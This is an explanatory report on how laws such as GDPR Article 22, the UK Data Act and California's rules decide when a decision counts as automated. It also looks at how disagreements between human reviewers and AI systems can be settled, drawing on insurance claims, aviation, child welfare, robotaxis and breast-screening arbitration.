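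SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit information to lenders and other businesses. After it supplied negative information about a woman whom the court papers call OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

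A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the result. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the answer was yes. The judges applied the three conditions of Article 22 in turn:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
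- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.
- The effects must be legal or similarly significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases", so the score played a "determining role" and affected the applicant significantly.

On this reasoning, the score is already a decision if a poor score nearly always leads to a refusal, and it hardly matters how carefully a bank employee read the file.

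Part of the CJEU's reasoning was the risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has invoked the right.

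The judgment leaves open how much influence is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the outcome depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about how banks use the score. The CJEU set no percentage, so it is unclear whether a score that leads to refusal in 60% of cases would qualify.

It is also uncertain how far the judgment applies to a company that uses its own model to make decisions. A home insurer that does this has all the information a customer might ask for, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker. A company that sold fraud scores to several insurers would be much more like SCHUFA. The later judgment in case C-203/22 (February 2025) dealt with the explanation an organisation has to give for an automated decision, not with who counts as having made it.

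### A large fine and a possible amendment

The Dutch data protection authority has since applied Article 22 to Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software automatically suspended the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings, and permanently closed an account if the low ratings persisted. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

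Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that the company calls the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in such decisions. The authority found that the deactivations were fully automated, so the case does not settle how much human review would have been enough.

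Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed letting organisations rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, which would remove the main obstacle for an insurer that wants to automate its claims. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed their position on the wider package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has a position too (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing text of Article 22 remains in force until those negotiations finish.

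### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone who applies this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying which cases count as meaningful involvement.

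Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

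Sensitive data is the main exception. An insurer could automate the burst-pipe claim if it provided these safeguards. But if the decision depended partly on the customer being in hospital when the pipe burst, the insurer would need either explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted guidance on what makes involvement meaningful. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

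- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every significant decision an organisation makes about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the decisions outside the sample. If a team applied the 20% sampling in Bara's HAIF to such decisions, the ICO would treat the other 80% as solely automated.

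The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. At level 6 of the ten-level scale, an adjuster who never opens the file during the veto period doesn't meet the ICO's criteria, even though they could have intervened.

People who design or build a system don't count as involved in its later decisions. However, the ICO accepts that a simple rule set by a person may leave the system with nothing to decide, as when a shop's software rejects a type of payment card that the shop doesn't take. Whether this applies to the head of claims' rule for small burst-pipe claims depends on what the software does. If it only checks the amount and whether there is a plumber's report, the head of claims has arguably made the decision. But if a model judges from photographs whether a pipe burst, it is evaluating the claim, and the payment is probably an automated decision.

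A later review doesn't change who made the original decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement", which is part of making the decision, from "human intervention", which is a review that someone can request after an automated decision has been made. An insurer therefore can't count an automated refusal as a human decision just because the customer can later ask for a person to review it.

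Most of this detail is provisional. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 and that the ICO planned to publish final guidance in the summer. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Organisations seem to need the clarification, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view of the principle in September 2026, finding that a person's mere presence is not enough, but its findings do not bind companies or courts.

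The same Act has a much easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer could veto a decision but never looked at the screen, the decision would seem not to count as entirely automated. Parliament could have used this wording for everyone else, but it chose a stricter test.

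### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA approves regulations on automated decisionmaking technology* quotes the definition of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must "review and analyze" both the output and any other relevant information, and must have "the authority to make or change the decision" on that basis.

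A reviewer has to meet all three requirements. The law firm Kegler Brown explains that if any is missing, the business has made the decision without human involvement and the regulations cover the technology. An adjuster who reads only a summary that omits the plumber's report fails the second requirement, however long they spend on the summary.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, so the rules could have applied to a tool even when a well-informed person made the final choice. The final version dropped this category. A business can now avoid the duties by giving a competent reviewer real authority and making sure the reviewer uses it.

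According to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, the regulations took effect on 1 January 2026 and give consumers the right to access information about this technology and to opt out of its use. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with those parts, as Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* notes. The duties apply to significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Insurance is not on the list, so they probably would not apply to the home insurer's claims desk in any case.

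### Human involvement and the high-risk class

The GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's two main laws on these systems, treat human involvement very differently. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision that a person has meaningfully reviewed, but the same review does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk under the AI Act, according to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026.

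A bank that scores loan applicants might therefore have a loan officer examine every file and allow the officer to disregard the score. This would help the bank under Article 22, subject to the SCHUFA judgment. The bank and its supplier would still have oversight duties under the AI Act.

This seems sensible, because the laws address different problems. Article 22 protects people from decisions made without anyone considering their case. The AI Act addresses the harm a faulty system can do across many cases, and a faulty score can mislead a careful loan officer as well as a careless one. If human involvement removed a system from the high-risk class, companies that rely on reviewers would no longer have a legal duty to train and support them.

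### Decisions that only a person may make

Some laws specify in advance who must make a decision. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may assist, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

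This rule differs from the general tests in two ways. The decision-maker must belong to a named profession, so an experienced claims manager with full authority would not qualify. The rule also restricts only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer can use software to speed up approvals without breaking it. A home insurer could voluntarily adopt the same policy by automating payments and reserving refusals for adjusters, who would then spend their time on the decisions most likely to harm a customer.

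California's 2026 measure on dismissals targets those based on AI alone. Such a rule is easier to satisfy on paper than the medical one. An employer could say that a manager approved each dismissal, and the dispute would then be about whether the manager did more than sign. The medical rule leaves less room for this because it lists what the clinician must consider, although a regulator would still need evidence that the clinician considered it.

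### Three versions of the claims desk

Suppose the insurer could organise its desk in three ways. In the first, adjusters have full authority but spend only 20 seconds on each file, so one adjuster could clear all 400 claims in a little over two hours. In the second, adjusters spend twelve minutes on each file and read everything, but they have to confirm the model's recommendation. In the third, they also have twelve minutes but can reject the recommendation. The table applies each test as if it covered home insurance, although the California and intelligence-services tests do not.

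| Test | 20 seconds per file | Full review, no power to override | Full review with power to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably automated | Automated | Human, unless the recommendation nearly always determines the outcome |
| UK, general test | Probably automated | Automated | Human |
| California | Probably automated | Automated | Human |
| UK, intelligence services | Human | Human only if the adjuster can influence the outcome | Human |

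The 20-second desk is a problem under all the general tests. An adjuster can't weigh a plumber's report against photographs in that time, and often won't even open both. A few files may be simple enough, which is why the table's answer is "probably". The ICO took a similar view in 2019, before the UK changed its law. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for an override. An insurer that cut an adjuster's bonus for overrides might therefore fail the test even if it allowed an hour per file.

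Extra time makes no difference if the adjuster has no override power. The refusal goes out even if the adjuster is certain that the pipe burst suddenly. It is less clear whether the law would count a person as the decision-maker if the adjuster can send objections to a supervisor who can change the outcome. California's definition seems to require one reviewer to have the knowledge, do the analysis and hold the authority, so the supervisor would have to study the file too. The UK's statutory wording is looser, and a court might accept that the adjuster and supervisor were meaningfully involved together. Under either law, referral to a supervisor helps only with the claims the supervisor considers.

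The tests could give different answers for the claims desk where adjusters have both the time and the power to overturn the model. Suppose the model recommends refusing 100 claims a day, and the adjusters overturn two. The UK and California tests mainly concern what the reviewer could do and did in each case, so all 100 decisions could count as human. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, a recommendation that determines the outcome 98% of the time might itself be the decision. The UK's instruction to consider profiling could lead a court towards the same conclusion, but profiling is only one factor, and EU judgments made after 2020 do not bind UK courts.

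Neither approach is fully satisfactory. The 98% alone doesn't show whether the adjusters defer to the model or the model is usually right. Judging each review separately avoids penalising an insurer for having an accurate model, but it depends on knowing what happened in the review, and the insurer controls most of the evidence. A brief note of which documents the adjuster read and why they agreed would be useful under either approach. The ICO already advises organisations to record how a person was involved.

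The consequences of failing also differ, which affects how risky it is for an insurer to admit that the 20-second review is a formality. In the EU, it would be admitting to a prohibited practice unless one of the exceptions applies. In the UK, the insurer could drop the review, call the decisions automated and provide the safeguards, as long as it used no sensitive data. If 5% of customers then contested the result, the ten adjusters would have about four hours for each of those 20 claims. A customer with a good case who contested the refusal would get a far better review than 20 seconds allows, but one who gave up after the refusal letter would get no human review.

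## Who prevails when a person and an AI system disagree

Even where the law counts the adjuster as the decision-maker, it mostly lets the insurer choose what happens when the adjuster and the model disagree. Suppose each can flag a claim for refusal. A bad claim is one the policy doesn't cover, and a good claim is one the insurer owes. When only one of them flags a claim, the insurer needs an arbitration rule, and there are five basic ones.

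Letting the adjuster's view prevail protects customers from model errors that a person can catch, for example when the model was never given a plumber's report. But the adjuster can also overrule the model when it is right, and is more likely to do so when tired or hurried.

If the model's decision prevails instead, similar claims get similar treatment at any hour, and no adjuster can favour a friend. But the adjuster handling a claim can't correct the model's mistakes, and the refusals would probably count as automated decisions under the GDPR.

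Under an "either" rule, a flag from the adjuster or the model is enough to refuse a claim. The insurer pays a bad claim only if both miss it, but a false alarm from either one means a valid claim is refused. Under a "both" rule, the adjuster and the model must both flag a claim before it is refused. Few customers lose money they are owed, but the insurer pays a bad claim whenever either one misses it. The AI Act's rule for biometric matches works this way, except that the two who must agree are both people.

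If a payment is refused only when both the person and the AI system flag it, either one can secure the payment by not flagging it. A "both" rule for refusals is therefore the same as an "either" rule for payments, and a policy under which "either may trigger action" is ambiguous until it specifies the action and what happens by default.

Finally, a third party such as a supervisor can decide the disputed claims. This adds a fresh judgement where it is most needed, but it takes time and misses claims on which the adjuster and the model make the same mistake. In breast screening, researchers have tried both the "either" rule and arbitration by a further radiologist (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*).

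### The arithmetic at the claims desk

Suppose the adjuster flags 80% of bad claims and 5% of good ones, while the model flags 85% of bad claims and 8% of good ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by the adjuster on a claim doesn't change the chance that the model makes one.

Let *a* be the share of claims that the adjuster flags and *m* the share that the model flags. Then:

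- both flag a share of *a* × *m*;
- at least one flags 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*);
- exactly one flags *a* + *m* − 2*am*, and these are the disputed claims;
- if an arbiter upholds a share *u* of disputed flags, the insurer refuses *am* + *u*(*a* + *m* − 2*am*).

Each formula has to be calculated separately for bad and good claims. The adjuster misses 20% of bad claims and the model misses 15%, so both miss 0.20 × 0.15, or 3%, and the "either" rule catches 97%. The "both" rule catches 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%. Among good claims, 0.95 × 0.92, or 87.4%, get no flag, so the "either" rule wrongly refuses 12.6%. The "both" rule wrongly refuses 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%.

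If a supervisor decides the disputed claims, upholding 70% of correct flags and 20% of wrong ones, both rates change. The adjuster and the model both flag 68% of bad claims and disagree on another 29%. Upholding 70% of those disputed flags adds 20.3 percentage points, so 88.3% of bad claims are refused. The adjuster and the model disagree on 12.2% of good claims, and upholding a fifth of those flags brings wrongful refusals to about 2.8%.

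The last two columns of the table assume that 40 of the day's 400 claims are bad.

| Rule | Bad claims caught | Good claims wrongly refused | Bad claims paid per day | Good claims refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster prevails | 80% | 5% | 8 | 18 |
| Model prevails | 85% | 8% | 6 | 29 |
| Either flags | 97% | 12.6% | 1 | 45 |
| Both flag | 68% | 0.4% | 13 | 1 |
| Supervisor decides disputes | 88.3% | 2.8% | 5 | 10 |

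The first row assumes the model's flags never change the adjuster's mind. In practice they sometimes will, and whether that helps depends on whether the adjuster gives way in the right cases.

Arbitration makes fewer errors of both kinds than the adjuster or the model alone. The improvement comes from the supervisor's judgement, since a supervisor who settled disputes by tossing a coin would catch 82.5% of bad claims and wrongly refuse 6.5% of good ones, exactly halfway between the adjuster and the model. However, the desk would produce about 56 disputes a day, and at twelve minutes each they would take about eleven hours, which is more than one supervisor can work in a day.

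### When the errors overlap

The adjuster's errors and the model's are probably not fully independent. If the plumber's report is missing from the file, both may go wrong for the same reason. An adjuster who sees the model's recommendation before forming a view may also adopt it, which is known as automation bias.

Suppose the adjuster and the model are each as accurate as before, but more of their errors fall on the same claims. The share of bad claims that both miss rises from 3% to 10%, and the share of good claims that both wrongly flag rises from 0.4% to 3%. The middle column of the next table shows the result. The last column shows the largest possible overlap, where the adjuster misses every bad claim that the model misses, and the model wrongly flags every good claim that the adjuster wrongly flags. The first figure in each cell is the share of bad claims caught, and the second is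 the share of good claims wrongly refused.

| Rule | Independent errors | Some overlap | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 97% and 12.6% | 90% and 10% | 85% and 8% |
| Both flag | 68% and 0.4% | 75% and 3% | 80% and 5% |
| Supervisor decides disputes | 88.3% and 2.8% | 85.5% and 4.4% | 83.5% and 5.6% |

When the overlap is greatest, the "either" rule does no better than the model alone and the "both" rule does no better than the adjuster alone, so the insurer would gain nothing by paying for a second opinion. Arbitration gets worse on both counts as the overlap grows, because the supervisor never sees a claim on which the adjuster and the model agree.

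The insurer can measure the overlap by having adjusters assess past claims whose correct outcome is known, without showing them the model's recommendation, and counting the share of bad claims that both the adjusters and the model missed. A share well above 3% would mean that the first table is too optimistic. Adjusters could reduce the overlap by recording their own view before they see the model's recommendation, though this takes longer and removes some of the help the model was meant to give.

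### Why pilots follow the collision-avoidance system

On 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on a collision course at the same altitude above Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. TCAS follows fixed rules and is much simpler than current AI, but it raises the same problem of whether to follow the person or the system when they disagree. An air traffic controller told the passenger crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The passenger crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two planes died.

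Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people had nearly collided when one crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend despite a TCAS instruction to climb. International rules at the time did not state clearly enough which instruction took priority. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even when it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

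There are good reasons for the system to prevail here. The crews have well under a minute, too little time for a discussion, and the controller at Überlingen could not see what instructions TCAS had given either crew. Most importantly, the two TCAS units coordinate so that one plane climbs while the other descends. This protection fails if one crew uses its own judgement, even if that judgement looks sensible from the cockpit. A crew that follows a faulty TCAS instruction might reject a correct one from the controller. But it is more dangerous for some crews to follow TCAS and others the controller than for all crews to follow the same one.

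### Allegheny County's supervised override

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records on the family to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal scored 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating. They could investigate a case with a low score without such approval.

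The system therefore prevailed by default, but only when it favoured investigation, and two people together could overrule it. This makes sense if leaving a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit, although an investigation harms families who have done nothing wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff treated wrong scores caused by a software fault. The tool had been reading some family records as zero, so it sometimes displayed the wrong score. The study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. For the later reports, the researchers could compare the score that staff saw with the one the tool should have displayed.

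Staff investigated only 66% of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory. They investigated 57% of the cases where the fault had caused that label. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the others.

Staff overrode the tool more often when its score was wrong, which is encouraging evidence for letting people override. But "wrong" here means that the score differed from the tool's own correct calculation, which could still be a poor guide to whether the child was in danger. The county did not assign cases at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that staff could still look up the correct records and had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. A claims adjuster who sees only the model's summary has no such independent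 source of information, so giving the adjuster the same override rule might achieve much less.

### Do remote staff command driverless taxis?

When a driverless taxi meets something its software can't interpret, it can contact a person in a remote office. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether these people direct the vehicle or only advise it.

Most of the companies replied that remote staff only advise. Aurora's driverless trucks cannot be driven remotely, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The trucks act on a suggestion only if the software finds a safe way to do so, and if nobody answers, they make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. May Mobility, Nuro and Zoox gave similar accounts. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who answer specific questions from the car, and the software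 can use or reject their answers. About 70 of these staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles, so they could hardly have been driving them. Waymo does have a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody had used it outside training, according to the company's letter to the senator.

Tesla, by contrast, says in its letter that remote staff can change the vehicle's path and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take over only if the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less and the software grants access, and they can drive it no faster than 10 mph.

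So at most of these companies the system has the final say, at least formally. But advice from remote staff can still lead a car to make a mistake, as appears to have happened in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January and asked remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

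The software could have rejected the answer, but it had sent the question because its own assessment was uncertain, and it apparently had no stronger evidence. A factual answer can determine what a car does as effectively as an order. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, reasonably concludes that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that the software would ignore dangerous advice. The report's suggestion that a slow connection might have misled the agent is less convincing, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off. One incident can't show how often such errors happen, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

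An arbitration rule that let either the software or the agent keep the car stationary might have prevented the error, because the car would have waited until both had determined that the way was clear. That rule would also leave more cars blocking roads unnecessarily. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, warns that remote staff can receive more requests for help than they can handle, causing delays that worsen as stranded robotaxis block one another.

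The engineer Philip Koopman doubts that the distinction between advice and control settles the legal position. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that providing a single additional input may be enough to make someone a driver. On this view, a remote agent who tells the car that a bus has no active signals is helping to drive it, even if the agent has no steering wheel.

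Police officers, unlike remote staff, are entitled to command a driverless car, but their authority has no effect if the car's software treats them as obstacles instead of recognising them. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, according to CBS News in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars had entered active construction zones, and one had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. Waymo then recalled its robotaxis because of problems at closed freeway lanes and at junctions where someone directs traffic by hand, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing*.

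### Mixing two commands

A person steering a robot arm or a powered wheelchair gives commands continuously, so nobody can stop to arbitrate each one. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe a method in which the machine predicts what the person is trying to do, such as which object they want to grasp, and calculates its own movement towards that goal. The robot then carries out a weighted mix:

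command = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

The person has full control when the weight α is 0, the machine has full control when it is 1, and they share control at any value in between. Dragan and Srinivasa's study of people operating a robot arm indicated that no single weight suits every situation. The weight should depend on the machine's confidence in its prediction and in the user, among other things. Giving the machine more weight helps when it has identified the right object and the movement is difficult, but if it has identified the wrong object, the person has to work against it.

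A mix of the two commands can also be worse than either one. Suppose a wheelchair is heading for a pillar and has to turn at least 20 degrees to miss it. The person steers 30 degrees to the left and the machine steers 30 degrees to the right. Either command alone would be safe, but with equal weights they cancel out and the wheelchair hits the pillar. Even if the machine has 75% of the weight, the wheelchair turns only 15 degrees to the right, which isn't enough. It avoids the pillar only if either the person or the machine has at least five-sixths of the weight.

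Mixing a person's command with the machine's is safe when every command between the two is acceptable. This is usually the case when they disagree about whether to move at 2 or 4 km/h, but not when they disagree about whether to go left or right. It would not have been the case at Überlingen either, where the average of "climb" and "descend" was to stay level. The burst-pipe customer claims €6,000, and the policy either covers the damage or doesn't, so paying €3,000 would be wrong whoever is right about the pipe. A better design would first check whether the person and the machine are aiming for the same outcome. It can mix their commands if they are, but has to choose one if they aren't.

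### Choosing a rule

How to settle a disagreement depends largely on whether the action can safely wait. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so aviation has to settle in advance whose instruction prevails. A taxi can often stop, so it is practical to let either the person or the AI system halt it and ask someone else, although stopping in a live traffic lane is itself dangerous. A home insurer usually has days, so a supervisor can review at least some disputes.

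Relative accuracy matters as well, but overall accuracy can be misleading. At the claims desk, the model catches more bad claims than the adjuster does, which might seem to be a reason to trust its refusals. But good claims are nine times as common as bad ones. With independent errors, the model would flag about 34 claims a day that the adjuster wouldn't, and about 27 of those would be good. The adjuster is therefore right in 80% of disputes like the burst-pipe claim. When the adjuster flags a claim and the model doesn't, however, the model is right 78% of the time. In both situations the better bet is whoever wants to pay, so neither should always prevail. (An adjuster may still hesitate to override the model, for fear of liability if it turns out to be right.)

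That calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If they are, the "both" rule is best, with about 14 errors a day compared with 15 for arbitration. Arbitration becomes better once paying a bad claim is more than about 1.1 times as harmful as refusing a good one, ignoring the supervisor's wages. The "either" rule is best only if paying a bad claim is more than about ten times as harmful. On these grounds, Allegheny County's preference for investigation is easier to defend than a similar preference for refusing insurance claims.

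The insurer's finances bias its judgement of that ratio. Paying a bad €6,000 claim appears in its accounts as a loss, while wrongly refusing a good one appears as a saving unless the customer complains. If the insurer considers only its own costs, it will tend to choose the "either" rule, under which 45 customers a day would lose money they are owed.

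## Arbitration in breast cancer screening

Breast screening is one of the few fields where researchers have measured arbitration between people and AI on tens of thousands of real cases. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. In a process called double reading, two specialists, or readers, examine each set of images, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

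Screening centres had arbitration procedures long before they had AI, because readers often disagree. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements and recall a woman without further discussion if both readers flag her. Others arbitrate every case that either reader flags. Centres also differ in who arbitrates. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, both original readers discuss the case with a head radiologist, so whoever raised the suspicion can defend it.

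Two percentages describe how well the process works: sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom it recalls, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall. Because fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer that screening finds, even a small drop in specificity means many unnecessary recalls.

Some cancers are diagnosed after a normal screening result but before the next scheduled round, often because the woman notices a symptom. These interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, so a system that found them at the earlier screening could be very valuable.

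### An AI system as the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used records from 50,000 women at two London centres to compare two ways of reading the same mammograms. Most of the mammograms dated from 2016, so the researchers already knew which women had developed cancer within 39 months. The "human arm" used the decisions of the two original readers. The "AI arm" kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the output of a Google system. Several of the researchers worked at Google.

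The system can't process some mammograms, including those of women with breast implants. This excluded 4,354 women, and unclear records excluded another 44, leaving 45,602.

Each centre used its own rules to determine which cases needed arbitration. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, decided 8,732 cases, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. They looked at the current mammogram and the previous one, if available, and then at the original readers' notes. In the AI arm, they saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas instead of the second reader's notes. The boxes came with no confidence score or explanation. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and the group trained with a ten-minute video, 100 worked examples and a short pilot.

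Having real people arbitrate is the study's main advantage over earlier research. Most of the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed were retrospective simulations, and several settled disputes by reusing the historical arbitration result or the second reader's original opinion. Those reused decisions can't show how an arbiter responds to a box drawn by an AI system.

### Fewer readings and more disputes

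Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of screen readings, from 91,204 to 45,602. The reduction is 46% after including women whose images the AI can't process, because they would still need two human readers. Arbitrations rose at both centres, but by very different amounts.

| Centre | Cases that go to arbitration | Human arm | AI arm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disagreements only | 891 | 2,158 | +142% |
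| 2 | Every case that either reader flags | 2,558 | 3,125 | +22% |

Centre 2 already arbitrated every flagged case, so its workload rose only because the AI flagged more women than the second reader had. At centre 1, the AI also created disputes in many cases where the two people had agreed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same system, reports that the original second readers at both centres could see the first reader's opinion. This probably made them less likely to disagree than software that assessed the images independently.

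Arbitration takes much longer than a normal reading. Warren and colleagues assume that it uses as much staff time as five single readings, and they report time savings of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. Applying that assumption to the counts above gives smaller savings of about 33% and 34%. Kelly and colleagues used the same assumption for 115,973 women at five screening services, including these two centres. Arbitration reads rose by 60.3% and total reader time fell by 32.1%. A saving of about a third therefore seems the safer estimate.

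The extra work may fall on different staff from those whose time is saved. Some services let specially trained radiographers read screening mammograms but not arbitrate. In those services, replacing a reader could free radiographers while giving scarce radiologists more work.

The amount of arbitration also depends on the AI's threshold for flagging a case. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the system at two services without affecting anyone's care. They had set the threshold using older mammograms, and it proved too low. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. A service that relied on this threshold would have had far more disputes than it had planned for. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks.

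### Why the final sensitivity looks so low

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Warren and colleagues had planned to test whether the AI arm was at most five percentage points worse on each measure, and it met that criterion on both. The difference in sensitivity amounts to nine women and could easily be due to chance.

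The original screening found just under half of the cancers counted in the study, mainly because the follow-up was long. The study counted every woman diagnosed within 39 months as a cancer case. Of these 723 women, 352 had cancers that the original screening found, 136 had interval cancers and 235 had cancers found at the next round, about three years later. If arbiters had reproduced every original decision, their sensitivity would have been 352 out of 723, or 48.7%. Some of the later cancers may have been invisible, or not yet present, at the first mammogram.

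Leaving out the next-round cancers raises sensitivity to about 69% in the AI arm and 68% in the human arm. For the 352 cancers that the original screening found, the figures are 92.3% and 92.6%.

The original process had recalled all 352 of these women, but new arbiters who saw the same images and the same readers' opinions recalled 92.6% of them and declined to recall the other 26. The result of arbitration therefore depends partly on who arbitrates, with or without AI.

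### Where the early warnings went

The next table shows sensitivity before and after arbitration. The "before" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader, human or AI, flagged her, so they show what the "either" rule would have achieved.

| When the cancer was found | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
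| Between rounds (interval) | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| At the next round | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 44 of the 136 women with interval cancers, compared with 21 in the human arm. After arbitration, those numbers fell to 12 and 8. This removed most of the AI's advantage, and Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader did not lead to earlier detection.

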